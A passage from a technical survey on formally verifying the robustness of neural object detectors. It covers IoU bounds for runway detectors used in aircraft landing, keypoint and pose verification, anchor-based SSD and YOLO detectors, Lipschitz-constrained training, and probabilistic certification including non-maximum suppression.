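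The method first uses a bound-propagation tool to compute a range for each of the four predicted coordinates over all allowed images. Linear verifiers can already do this, because each coordinate is one output of the network. The method then computes a lower bound on the IoU over all boxes whose coordinates lie in those ranges. If this bound is at least 0.5, the property holds.

Suppose the true box is [0, 0, 10, 10] and the first step shows that each predicted coordinate stays within 1 of its true value. The predicted box's left and bottom sides then lie between −1 and 1, and its right and top sides between 9 and 11.

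The simplest way to do the second step is with plain interval arithmetic, which bounds each part of the formula separately:

- The predicted box is between 9 − 1 = 8 and 11 + 1 = 12 units wide, and equally tall, so P lies between 64 and 144.
- The shared area cannot extend beyond the true box, so it is between 8 and 10 units wide, and equally tall. I therefore lies between 64 and 100.

The IoU is smallest when I is small and P is large, which gives

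IoU ≥ I_min / (T + P_max − I_min) = 64 / (100 + 144 − 64) = 64/180 = 0.36.

This bound is correct but does not prove the threshold of 0.5. It combines a shared area of 64, which requires the predicted box to be [1, 1, 9, 9], with a predicted area of 144, which requires [−1, −1, 11, 11], and the predicted box cannot be both at once. The upper bound has the same weakness. It is 100 / (100 + 64 − 100) = 1.56, although an IoU can never exceed 1.

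### Why the minimum lies at a corner

Cohen and colleagues instead compute the exact minimum. They show that the IoU falls, or stays at zero, as any one coordinate moves away from its true value, whatever the other three are.

If the right side of the predicted box is already to the right of the true box's right side, moving it further right while the other sides stay fixed enlarges the predicted box without adding any shared area. The union grows, so the IoU falls.

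If the right side is to the left of the true side, moving it further left by a small distance d removes a strip from the predicted box. Let h be the height of the predicted box, and let a and b be the width and height of the shared area, so that I = ab. The shared area loses db. The union loses only the part of the strip outside the true box, which is d(h − b). The new IoU is

(I − db) / (U − d(h − b)).

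Both the numerator and the denominator may shrink, but the fraction still falls as long as bU > I(h − b). Dividing by b gives U > a(h − b). This holds whenever the boxes overlap, because a(h − b) is the area of the part of the predicted box directly above and below the shared area, which is only part of the union. The same argument applies to the other three sides.

If we start from any box within the ranges and move its coordinates one at a time to whichever end of the range gives the lower IoU, no move raises the IoU, and after four moves every coordinate is at one end of its range. The minimum IoU is therefore at one of the 2⁴ = 16 corners of the ranges, all of which a program can check almost instantly. The table shows five of them for the example.

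| Predicted box | Shared area | Predicted area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 9, 9] | 64 | 64 | 0.64 |
| [−1, −1, 9, 9] | 81 | 100 | 0.68 |
| [1, 1, 11, 11] | 81 | 100 | 0.68 |
| [1, −1, 9, 11] | 80 | 96 | 0.69 |
| [−1, −1, 11, 11] | 100 | 144 | 0.69 |

The exact minimum IoU is 0.64, which proves that the 0.5 threshold is met. To find this minimum, an implementation has to choose the lower or upper limit of each coordinate separately. Read literally, the formula printed by Cohen and colleagues compares only two boxes, one with every coordinate at its lower limit and one with every coordinate at its upper limit. Both have an IoU of 0.68, so that check would miss the worst box. If the ranges are so wide that the left side could pass the right side, or the bottom side the top, the method sets the lower bound to zero.

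The calculated minimum is exact only for the ranges from the first step, so the network's true worst case may be better. For example, if noise always moves the whole box sideways, the left and right sides move together and the network never predicts [1, 1, 9, 9].

### Results on the approach to Reykjavík

The runway detector has three convolutional and three fully connected layers, takes colour images of 256 × 256 pixels and outputs only the four coordinates. Cohen and colleagues selected 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of about 0.6 to 2 kilometres. They tested noise that changes each pixel independently by up to ε, brightness changes that add the same amount to every pixel, and contrast changes.

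The table shows the percentage of boxes certified at a threshold of 0.5. CROWN-IBP needs less computation because it uses plain intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the output.

| Change to the image | Size | CROWN, plain intervals for IoU | CROWN, exact IoU bounds | CROWN-IBP, exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% | 8.3% |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% | 0% |
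| Noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% | 0% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% | 0% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% | 0% |

At noise 0.0004, exact IoU bounds raised the share of certified boxes from a quarter to nearly all, and added negligible computation compared with the first step. The quality of the first step matters just as much, since the same exact bounds certified only 8.3% with CROWN-IBP, and IBP alone certified nothing on any test. At twice the noise, even the best combination certified little more than a quarter. None of these methods searches for counterexamples, so the remaining boxes are UNKNOWN.

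The noise and brightness percentages are consistent with a total of 36 images, not 40 (for example, 35 out of 36 is 97.2%). The detector may have already missed the threshold on the other four. If so, the percentages would be lower when calculated over all 40 selected images.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness level, so the set contains no 8-bit image other than the original. The same was true of the smallest radius in the early-exit experiments. The brightness results are more meaningful, since 0.004 is about one full level. They are also easier to obtain, because one number describes the whole change and CROWN can track how every pixel depends on it.

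With a brightness change of 0.002, the detector was least stable far from the runway, where the lower bound on the IoU fell to 0.34 for one image. This is partly because distant runways have smaller boxes, and the same pixel error lowers the IoU of a small box more. The true boxes cover between 70 and 706 pixels. If every coordinate may be off by two pixels, the IoU can drop to 0.26 for a box of 7 × 10 pixels but stays above 0.71 for a box of 22 × 32 pixels. A fixed IoU threshold is therefore much stricter for distant runways. Cohen and colleagues leave open at what distance a detector should be stable and which threshold it should meet.

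The study covers a network that returns one box with no score. The definition of the property allows several candidate boxes but assumes that the box with the highest score for the original image keeps the highest score under every change. Verifying a system that chooses between boxes would also require proving this assumption. Common detectors also adjust preset anchor boxes and remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS), and neither study models these steps.

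### Added layers compared with exact bounds

Elboher and colleagues compared their added layers with the two-step method on digits and runways, with a limit of five minutes per query.

| Data and method | SAFE | UNSAFE | UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-OD, CROWN-IBP with exact IoU bounds | 240 | 0 | 440 |
| MNIST-OD, added layers with α,β-CROWN | 183 | 240 | 257 |
| LARD, CROWN-IBP with exact IoU bounds | 263 | 0 | 457 |
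| LARD, added layers with α,β-CROWN | 175 | 259 | 286 |

The last row of the published table lists 135 SAFE results, but the count would have to be 175 to fit both the total of 434 solved queries in the text and the 720 queries in the other LARD rows.

They conclude that their method is more reliable because it settles far more queries. That advantage comes entirely from finding counterexamples, which the two-step method does not look for. Their method proved fewer boxes SAFE than the two-step method on both data sets, even though the two-step method used CROWN-IBP, a weak choice, for its first step. They did not test plain CROWN, which worked best in the Airbus experiments, because it did not support the values of ε they used.

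The smaller number of proofs is surprising, because added layers should be able to produce good bounds. In the example with the 10 × 10 box, an IoU above 0.5 is equivalent to 1.5I − 0.5P > 50. Plain intervals give only 1.5 · 64 − 0.5 · 144 = 24. McCormick's inequalities, with a and b for the width and height of the shared area and w and h for those of the predicted box, give I ≥ 8a + 8b − 64 and P ≤ 12w + 8h − 96, and therefore

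1.5I − 0.5P ≥ (12a − 6w) + (12b − 4h) − 48.

The first bracket is at least 48 and the second is at least 64, so the whole expression is at least 64, which proves that the threshold is met. These bounds work because they account for the shared area growing with the predicted box. In a full network, they could also account for how the coordinates depend on each other.

The missing proofs are probably not due to a lack of time. The average query took under three seconds, but the average would have been nearly two minutes if all 257 UNKNOWN digit queries had run for five minutes. The verifier may have stopped early, or the average may exclude queries that timed out.

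Combining the two approaches, with a counterexample search followed by exact IoU bounds, would be a simple improvement on either. A query that a sound method proves SAFE has no valid counterexample, so the proofs and counterexamples cover different queries. If the methods ran on the same queries, the 240 proofs from exact bounds and the 240 counterexamples together settle 480 of the 680 digit queries, compared with 423 for the added layers alone. On runways, the combination would settle at least 522 of 720 instead of 434.

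### From a box to the aircraft's position

A landing system needs the aircraft's position, and the detector's box is an intermediate step towards calculating it. Zouzou and colleagues describe a common design with three stages. First, the detector finds the runway and the system crops the image to the predicted box. A second network then finds keypoints in the crop, such as the runway's four corners. Finally, a geometric method called Perspective-n-Point (PnP) calculates the camera's position from the keypoints' locations in the image and their known real-world positions.

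A high IoU does not guarantee a usable crop. In the example above, [1, 1, 9, 9] has an IoU of 0.64 and passes the threshold, but it cuts a strip off every side of the true box. The true box is the smallest rectangle around the runway, so corners of the runway lie on its edges, and cropping to the predicted box removes them. Zouzou and colleagues write that the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners, so they also require intersection over area, the share of the true box that the predicted box covers, to equal 1.

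This extra requirement is easier to verify than the IoU. The predicted box contains the true box exactly when its left and bottom sides are at or below the true values and its right and top sides are at or above them. These are four linear inequalities, which any standard verifier accepts. The system can also enlarge the crop to make them hold. If every coordinate is within 1 of its true value, adding a margin of 1 on each side guarantees that the crop contains the whole runway. The largest possible crop is then [−2, −2, 12, 12], with an IoU of 100/196, or 0.51, which still meets the original threshold. Zouzou and colleagues choose their margins from errors on a separate set of images, so their guarantee is only statistical.

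Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, verified a keypoint network from a prototype landing system developed by Boeing. The network has 75 layers, about 2 million parameters and about 1.6 million nonlinear elements. For each of 16 points on the runway, it produces a heatmap, an image in which each pixel's value gives how likely the point is to be there. The system then selects the pixel with the highest value. The property requires all 16 selected pixels to stay the same under every allowed change.

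They extended their verifier, Venus, to this type of network and tested 20 images with a limit of three hours per query. With noise of up to 10⁻⁸, it proved all 20 robust. With noise of up to 10⁻³, it proved none, found counterexamples for eight and timed out on 12. The network tolerated uniform changes much better. It was robust to brightness changes of up to 0.0005 on 18 images and to contrast changes of up to 0.005 on all 20.

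### Does the smaller tolerance cover both stages?

Cohen and colleagues combine the two results by taking the smaller tolerance for each kind of change. Their detector is stable on every tested image for noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the keypoint network is stable for noise of up to 10⁻⁸, so they suggest that the two stages together can tolerate noise of up to 10⁻⁸. They call this combination naive, and it proves nothing about a system that runs one stage after the other.

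The first stage's box determines the crop that the second stage of that system receives. Noise therefore affects the second network through both the pixel values and the position and size of the crop. The effect through the crop can be far larger. Suppose a white runway marking with brightness 0.9 lies next to asphalt with brightness 0.3. If the crop shifts by a thousandth of a pixel and the system interpolates between neighbouring pixels, the brightness at that edge changes by about 0.0006. That is 60,000 times the noise that the second proof allows, although the shift hardly affects the IoU.

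The property for the second stage would have to change too. If the crop moves one pixel to the right, a runway corner should appear one pixel further left inside it, so a correct network would violate the requirement that every keypoint stay at the same pixel. The property should constrain the keypoint's position in the original image, which depends on both networks' outputs.

The existing keypoint proofs would also have to be redone for a detector's crops, because Boeing's network takes the whole camera image, reduced from 4000 × 3096 to 112 × 112 pixels in greyscale. The combined success rates are uncertain as well, because the two studies used different images. For a brightness change of 0.006, Cohen and colleagues list a combined rate of 80%, the same rate they give for each stage. If each stage failed on a different fifth of the images, only 60% would pass both.

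The smaller tolerance would be valid if the crop never changed. Many systems round the box to whole pixels, so a verifier could try to prove that each coordinate always rounds to the same number. The second network would then receive a fixed crop with a little noise, and its own robustness proof for that crop would apply. Ordinary resizing does not invalidate the proof, because a weighted average of pixels cannot have more noise than the noisiest pixel in it. But keeping each coordinate within one rounding interval is much stricter than requiring an IoU of 0.5.

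Another option is to check every crop that the first stage allows. If each coordinate can take three whole-number values, there are 3⁴ = 81 crops, and each requires a separate proof for the second network. With seven values per coordinate, there are 2,401. Each query can take up to three hours, so this is practical only if the first stage gives narrow ranges.

### Errors that keypoints share

Requiring every keypoint to stay at exactly the same pixel is stricter than a landing system needs, because the position estimate can tolerate small errors. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) describes a way to convert a limit on the position error into a separate error allowance for each keypoint. Each allowance must be small enough to be safe even if all the other keypoints are off by their full allowances, so the method rejects many harmless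 combinations of errors.

For example, if the position error depends on the sum of two keypoint errors, and that sum must stay between −2 and 2, separate allowances might limit each error to between −1 and 1. Errors of 3 and −2 would violate both allowances, although their sum, 1, is within the allowed range.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify the joint condition directly. They compute a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce for the allowed images. An optimiser then searches this set for heatmaps whose highest pixels give a forbidden combination of errors. If there are none, the network is robust. If the search finds any, the result is UNKNOWN, because the set may include heatmaps that the network never produces. The method is therefore sound but incomplete.

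The tests used images of a parked aeroplane with 23 keypoints and a network of about 657,000 parameters. The allowed images were blends of the original photograph and versions with added objects, such as people or vehicles. One test used a single added object that did not overlap the aeroplane, and allowed errors of up to 5 degrees in rotation, 2 metres in two directions and 10 metres in the third. The joint method certified 196 of 198 images, while using separate allowances certified none. At a fifth of that tolerance, the joint method certified only 10 of 97 images, although 86 passed a test with 100 random samples. The proofs cover the keypoint errors but not the limits in degrees and metres, because the step from position errors to keypoint errors uses a linear approximation.

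The number of keypoints also matters. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) reports that the worst undetected error along the approach path, at one kilometre from the runway, exceeds 400 metres with four keypoints and falls to about 32 metres with 20. A stable set of four runway corners may therefore still give a poor position estimate.

No published proof covers the whole chain from image to position for a realistic detector. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, instead search such a chain for the image rotations and contrast changes that cause the largest position error. The detector they use returns boxes and runway corners together. Their search is certain to approach the worst case eventually only if the error varies smoothly, which requires the same box to keep the highest confidence throughout.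 If the highest confidence switches to another box, the estimated position can jump. Even when the condition holds, a search that stops after a limited number of steps can miss a larger error.

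## SSD and YOLO detectors with anchor boxes

The runway detectors in the previous section output the coordinates of one box directly. Many widely used detectors, including SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector), YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, start instead from anchor boxes, which are preset boxes of several shapes spread over the image. For each anchor, the network outputs four offsets that shift and rescale it. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for proving that such a detector keeps its box in the right place, and reports that this method is the first to work on realistic variants of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3.

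### From offsets to a box

Let an anchor have horizontal centre pₓ and width p_w, and let oₓ and o_w be the corresponding offsets. The formulas below give the predicted box's horizontal centre and width. The vertical centre and height follow the same pattern.

| Detector | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | pₓ + v₁ · oₓ · p_w | p_w · exp(v₂ · o_w) |
| YOLOv2 | s · (σ(oₓ) + pₓ) | s · p_w · exp(o_w) |
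| YOLOv3 variant | s · (2σ(oₓ) − 0.5 + pₓ) | s · p_w · (2σ(o_w))² |

In SSD, v₁ and v₂ are fixed constants. YOLO divides the image into a grid of cells that are s pixels wide, so pₓ is the cell's column number and p_w is the anchor's width in cells. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) lies between 0 and 1, which keeps a YOLOv2 box's centre inside its cell, but the centre can approach the cell's edge only if the offset is extreme. The YOLOv3 variant avoids this by letting the centre move up to half a cell outside the cell. It also keeps the width below four times the anchor's width, whereas the exponential has no upper limit.

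For a worked example, take an SSD anchor that is 10 units wide and tall with its centre at (5, 5), and let v₁ = 0.1 and v₂ = 0.2. If the offsets are 0.5 and −0.3 for the centre, 0.4 for the width and 0 for the height, then

- the centre is (5 + 0.1 · 0.5 · 10, 5 − 0.1 · 0.3 · 10) = (5.5, 4.7);
- the width is 10 · e^0.08 = 10.83 and the height is 10.

Subtracting and adding half the width and height gives the box [0.08, −0.3, 10.92, 9.7]. Its IoU with the true box [0, 0, 10, 10] is 0.86. (Positions are relative to the true box's lower-left corner, so they can be negative.)

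### Where step-by-step bounds lose precision

A verifier could add these formulas to the network as extra layers and bound them one after another, but it would then have to enclose the exponential between two straight lines. If a YOLOv2 width offset lies between −1 and 1, the box is between 0.37 and 2.72 times as wide as the anchor. At an offset of 0 the box is as wide as the anchor, but the upper line gives 1.54 times that width, so the verifier allows for a box 54% wider than the real one. Computing the sides, the areas and their ratio loosens the bounds further.

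Plain intervals handle the exponential and the sigmoid exactly, because an increasing function takes its lowest and highest values at the ends of a range. They lose precision when the centre and size are converted to sides. Suppose that, for the SSD anchor above, both centre offsets lie between −1 and 1, and both size offsets between −1.12 and 0.91. The centre then lies between 4 and 6 in each direction, and the width and height between 8 and 12. The left side is the centre minus half the width, so it lies between 4 − 6 = −2 and 6 − 4 = 2. The right side lies between 8 and 12.

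The exact IoU bounds of Cohen and colleagues start from such ranges for the sides. Here the worst box within them is [2, 2, 8, 8], with an IoU of 0.36, so the proof fails at the usual threshold of 0.5. But the network cannot produce this box, which is 6 units wide, because it never predicts a width below 8. The left side reaches 2 only when the centre is at 6, and the right side is then at least 10.

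### Bounding IoU over the offsets

Brückner and colleagues keep the link between opposite sides by changing coordinates. For a box with left side x₁ and right side x₂, the sum x₁ + x₂ is twice the centre and the difference x₂ − x₁ is the width. The method has four steps:

1. Bound propagation gives a range for each offset.
2. The decoding formulas turn the ends of each range into exact limits on the centre, width and height.
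3. These limits become linear constraints on the sides. In the example, both x₁ + x₂ and x₂ − x₁ must lie between 8 and 12.
4. The algorithm finds the lowest and highest IoU of any box that meets the constraints.

In a plot of x₁ against x₂, the constraints form a tilted rectangle. Moving one side of the box towards or away from its true position always changes the IoU, so the IoU can reach its minimum or maximum strictly inside the rectangle only where both sides match the true box. Along an edge of the rectangle, both sides of the box move at once, and the IoU can switch between rising, falling and staying constant only where one of them passes its true position.

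That leaves 13 candidates: the four corners, up to eight points where an edge line meets the true position of the left or right side, and the true position itself. The vertical direction has 13 more, so the algorithm checks at most 13 · 13 = 169 boxes, however large the network is. It discards any that violate the constraints. (The printed pseudocode starts the minimum at 0 and the maximum at 1, so neither could ever change. An implementation has to swap the two.)

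In the example, many of the candidates coincide. The lowest IoU is 64/100 = 0.64, for boxes such as [0, 0, 8, 8]. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the property holds.

These bounds are optimal if the verifier has only a separate range for each of the four offsets. The proof also requires anchors of positive size and decoding formulas that each depend on one offset and always increase with it, as all the formulas in the table do. As with the earlier IoU bounds, the network's true worst case may be better than the bound.

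The detector also has to choose among its anchors. The runway study assumed that the box with the highest score stays the same, but Brückner and colleagues check every box that could have the highest score. Suppose three boxes have scores in the ranges 0.7 to 0.9, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.1 to 0.3. The first always scores at least 0.7, so the third can never score highest, but the second might. The property holds only if the first two boxes both have a high enough IoU for every allowed change. The algorithm also checks the class and requires the highest score to pass a threshold. If too many boxes could score highest, it splits the query before computing any IoU.

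### Results on four detectors

Brückner and colleagues built the method into Venus, the verifier from the keypoint study, and tested four networks on 50 images each. Every network detected the object correctly in its images before the images were altered. Three of the networks find runways in LARD images. One is an SSD network with 11.3 million parameters, and the other two are versions of YOLOv3-tiny, a small YOLOv3 design, with 8.7 million parameters each.

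The fourth is the reduced YOLOv2 from the verification competition, applied to everyday photographs that contain a single object. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it predicts five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, for a total of 845. The competition's queries have no IoU requirement, so Brückner and colleagues added one.

The table shows how many of the 50 images the method certified, with the mean time per query in brackets.

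| Network and image size | Brightness, 0.1 | Brightness, 0.3 | Contrast, 0.5 | Horizontal motion blur, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 | 40 (731 s) | 9 (458 s) | 14 (743 s) | Not tested |
| YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | 47 (24 s) | 28 (39 s) | 36 (36 s) | Not tested |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 × 64 | 50 (20 s) | 50 (56 s) | 49 (59 s) | 50 (32 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 × 128 | 50 (191 s) | 42 (381 s) | 40 (429 s) | 50 (153 s) |

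Almost all the other images were UNSAFE rather than UNKNOWN. Only three of the 5,600 queries timed out across the four networks, seven sizes of change and four blur angles. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.1 is about 25 levels out of 255. In the Airbus experiments, a change of 0.008 left a third of the boxes uncertified, though on a different network and without splitting.

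As in the Airbus brightness tests, each change has a single parameter, so the queries are easier to solve than expected for their size. Brückner and colleagues report no results for noise that alters every pixel independently, which is harder to verify.

The smaller YOLOv3 network was more robust to brightness changes than the larger one, although it scored lower on the standard accuracy measure for detectors (86.6% against 98.8%). On the smaller network, the number of certified images fell from 49 to none as the contrast change rose from 0.8 to 1.0, probably because a contrast change of 1.0 can multiply every pixel by zero, producing a black image with no visible runway.

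### Tighter bounds and simpler pooling

To measure the gain over earlier bounds, Brückner and colleagues put the method of Cohen and colleagues into the same verifier. On the SSD network with a brightness change of 0.02, the new IoU ranges were 50% to 65% narrower. The average running time barely changed, falling from 114.5 to 114.1 seconds. In the other tests on SSD and YOLOv2, it rose or fell by at most about 5%.

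They explain that tighter bounds avoid a significant amount of splitting but take longer to compute. A simpler explanation, suggested by their own counts, is that there was little time to save. In the test at 0.02, the number of subproblems fell only from 378 to 370. The tighter bounds cover all boxes, including many that could never have the highest score, and tightening the bounds on those boxes does not help the proof.

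Replacing max pooling with average pooling helped far more. Detectors usually shrink the image with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Brückner and colleagues used average pooling, which is linear, so it needs no approximation. For comparison, they also trained a 64 × 64 YOLOv3 network with max pooling. With a brightness change of 0.3, the verifier certified 15 images on the max-pooling network in an average of 1,602 seconds per query and timed out on 33. With average pooling, it certified all 50 in 56 seconds per query. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.6% with average pooling and 86.9% with max pooling.

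The YOLOv3 networks also needed better bounds for their activation function, the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant α instead of setting them to 0. A verifier can bound this function from below with a line of any slope between α and 1. Brückner and colleagues use either α or 1, whichever leaves less area between the line and the function. For α = 0.1 and inputs between −2 and 5, a slope of 1 instead of 0.1 reduces the area between the upper and lower lines from 15.75 to 6.3.

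### Distance from detectors in use

The verified networks have the output format of real detectors and millions of parameters, but they take very small images. A standard SSD takes 300 × 300 images, which have more than five times as many pixels as those of the verified SSD. For the 64 × 64 network, Brückner and colleagues cropped the images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size, which removed the distant runways that made the Airbus detector unstable. The YOLOv2 network has a much smaller backbone (the layers that extract features from the image) than the original YOLOv2, and its developers trained it on adversarial examples.

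Practitioners have also moved to later designs. Zouzou and colleagues use YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 to find runways, and Yellakara and Surapu (2026), in *AI-Powered Runway Safety*, use YOLOv11 to find debris on them. YOLOv6 and YOLOv11 have no anchor boxes. Such detectors typically predict the distance from a point to each side of the box, with a separate output for each side. The earlier bounds on the sides are then already as tight as the output ranges allow, and the main obstacle is the size of the network.

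### What a proof for one object leaves out

The guarantee covers only the highest-scoring box in images with a single object. Brückner and colleagues argue that ignoring the other boxes loses no generality, because the steps that remove duplicates always keep the highest-scoring one. But a complete detector may return more than one box. If it finds the runway with a score of 0.9 and mistakes a road for a second runway with a score of 0.6, its output is wrong under their own definition, which requires the number of boxes to match the number of objects. The simplified detector returns only the runway box, so its output counts as correct.

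A proof therefore shows that the highest-scoring box stays on the object, but does not rule out false detections elsewhere. With several objects, that box covers only one of them, so the detector could miss the others without violating the property. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes duplicate removal, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

### Training detectors for stability

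Average pooling makes a detector easier to verify but not necessarily more stable. Certified training aims for both by including a verifier's bounds in the training objective. Cohen and colleagues suggest using their IoU bounds in this way. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) cites a YOLOv2-based runway detector that Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified with IBP, on LARD crops of 128 × 128 pixels with independent noise on every pixel. The *LipSSD* paper describes such methods as not yet applicable to large detectors.

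LipSSD itself limits how fast the network's output can change. A function g is L-Lipschitz if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every input x and change δ,

where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers all have L = 1 has L = 1 as a whole. For a classifier, this gives a certificate without any bound propagation. The difference between two class scores can change by at most √2 · ‖δ‖, so if the winner leads by m, no change smaller than m/√2 can alter the class. A lead of 1.4, for example, gives a radius of 0.99.

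Lébé and colleagues rebuilt SSD mostly from layers with Lipschitz constant L = 1. They kept the convolutions close to orthogonal, which prevents gradients from vanishing during training, and replaced ReLU with an activation that sorts values. They left the layers that predict box offsets unconstrained because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can learn numerical outputs. They also kept the usual step that removes duplicate detections.

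LipSSD's robustness is measured under attack, but none of its detections are certified. The table gives the mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. One attack targets the box coordinates and the other tries to make objects vanish. The perturbation norm ‖δ‖ can be up to 3 on Pascal VOC, the collection of everyday photographs used for the YOLOv2 benchmark, and up to 1 on LARD and on KITTI, a set of driving scenes.

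| Data | No attack, SSD and LipSSD | Coordinate attack, SSD and LipSSD | Vanishing attack, SSD and LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 78.7, 56.6 | 2.6, 33.2 | 2.2, 37.4 |
| KITTI | 79.8, 76.8 | 27.5, 70.4 | 32.7, 75.9 |
| LARD | 95.1, 94.8 | 1.6, 20.3 | 16.0, 47.7 |

On KITTI, LipSSD resists both attacks well and loses only three points on ordinary images, compared with 22 on Pascal VOC. On LARD, it does much better than SSD under attack but still misses most runways when the attack targets the coordinates, even though the allowed change is small. A change of size 1, spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 LARD image, alters each value by about a seventh of one brightness level. The scores under attack are upper limits on the true robustness, because a stronger attack could lower them.

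Adversarial training can add to the effect. Lébé and colleagues applied it to an ordinary SSD and to a variant of LipSSD with a looser Lipschitz limit. At ‖δ‖ = 5, the LipSSD variant scored 53.7 and the ordinary SSD scored 38.4 under a label-changing attack that was not used in training. The variant did slightly worse than the ordinary SSD under the two attacks that were used in training. A LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD but runs at the same speed.

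A certificate for LipSSD would need a limit on how far the box can move. The unconstrained layers still have a finite Lipschitz constant. One could compute it after training and combine it with the IoU bounds of Brückner and colleagues, but it may be too large to prove anything useful. Bound propagation could also struggle with LipSSD, because sorting values requires the same maximum operation that made max pooling slow to verify.

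## A full YOLO pipeline with duplicate removal

A YOLO detector usually predicts several boxes for the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the duplicates. The proofs in the previous section did not need NMS because they kept only the highest-scoring box, which makes sense only for images with one object. Liu and colleagues include NMS and verify full-size detectors on images with several objects, but their guarantee is probabilistic.

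### How NMS can delete the right box

NMS uses a confidence threshold ι and an overlap threshold η, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.25 and 0.45. It works as follows:

1. Discard every box with a confidence below ι.
2. Keep the remaining box with the highest confidence.
3. Delete every other box of the same class whose IoU with the kept box is at least η.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the boxes that are left, until every box has been kept or deleted.

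Suppose two cars stand side by side. The left car's true box is [0, 0, 10, 10], and the detector predicts three "car" boxes, A, B and C. A fits the left car, C fits the right car exactly, and B lies between the cars and fits poorly.

| Box | Coordinates | Confidence | IoU with the left car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [1, 0, 11, 10] | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| B | [4, 0, 14, 10] | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| C | [7.7, 0, 17.7, 10] | 0.83 | 0.13 |

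The IoU is 0.54 between A and B, 0.46 between B and C, and 0.20 between A and C. NMS keeps C, deletes B because it overlaps C too much, and then keeps A, so the detector finds both cars.

If noise raises B's confidence to 0.82 and lowers C's to 0.81, NMS keeps B first and deletes both A and C as duplicates of B. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, B matches neither car, so the detector misses both.

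A small movement can have a similar effect. Suppose the confidences keep their original values but C moves 0.2 units to the right. Its IoU with B falls from 0.46 to 0.44, so C no longer deletes B, and B then deletes A. The detector misses the left car, although A's position and confidence haven't changed.

Liu and colleagues call this failure object disappearance. It occurs when no box left after NMS has both the right class and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.

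### Why verifiers struggle with NMS

Bound propagation gives a range for each box's confidence, so the order of the boxes is uncertain when their ranges overlap. Ten boxes whose ranges all overlap could be in any of 3,628,800 orders. Within each order, every pair of boxes whose IoU might be above or below η adds another choice between deleting and keeping a box.

A verifier also cannot simply set every quantity to its worst value, as it could for the IoU of a single box. B could delete A, but C prevents this by deleting B, so whether a higher confidence for B does any harm depends on C.

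Size is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues count 25,200 candidate boxes for a YOLO network with 640 × 640 images, which makes about 318 million pairs of boxes. They also estimate that even basic bound propagation through such a network could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. They therefore treat the network as a black box and estimate its output ranges from samples.

### Step 1: estimating the output ranges

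The method runs the detector on 30,000 randomly altered copies of the image and records the largest change in each of the network's outputs. In the main experiments, every pixel value changes independently by a random amount between −ε and ε. The method then runs the detector on 5,000 new copies and finds the smallest factor c such that multiplying all the recorded changes by c covers the new outputs too. For example, if one output changed by at most 0.10 in the first batch and 0.12 in the second, c is at least 1.2.

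The second batch provides the guarantee, and it needs few samples because it determines only one number. Suppose more than 1% of all possible copies need a factor larger than c. Then each fresh copy had less than a 99% chance of needing a factor of c or less, so the chance that all N fresh copies did so is below 0.99ᴺ. This is under 1% once N reaches 459, however many outputs the network has.

Liu and colleagues rely on a more general theorem. For the ranges to cover a share 1 − α of all copies with confidence 1 − β, it requires

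N ≥ (2/α) · (ln(1/β) + ln(2/α)) + 2.

With their α = β = 0.0099, this is about 2,000. By the simpler argument, their 5,000 copies are enough to show with more than 99% confidence that the ranges cover at least 99.9% of copies. Applying the general theorem to all 25,200 boxes at once would take over 11 million samples.

### Step 2: checking NMS over the ranges

The method avoids listing the possible orders by looking for one safe box. A box i is safe if two conditions hold for every output within the ranges:

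- Box i has the right class, a confidence of at least ι and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.
- Any box of the same class that could delete box i also has an IoU of at least τ with the true box.

The detector finds the object if at least one box is safe. NMS either keeps that box or deletes it because of another box, which is in the final output and, by the second condition, also fits the object. The proof works for any order of the boxes.

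The test is sound for the ranges but can reject a detector that works. In the car example, A is not safe even without noise, because B has a higher confidence, overlaps A by 0.54 and fits the left car badly. The test does not account for C deleting B first. It also fails if each of two good boxes drops below the confidence threshold for some outputs while the other stays above it.

The optimiser Gurobi finds the lowest possible IoU by testing whether I − tU can be negative for different values of t, where I is the shared area and U the union. This avoids dividing by the union, as Elboher and colleagues did with their added layers. Most candidate boxes cannot affect the object, so the method discards them beforehand. The NMS check takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.

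### Step 3: refining the ranges

The ranges bound each output separately, so they include many combinations that the network never produces. When step 2 finds a combination y that breaks the conditions, step 3 estimates the distance from y to the nearest output the network can produce. It then removes a ball of that radius around y from the region and repeats the NMS check.

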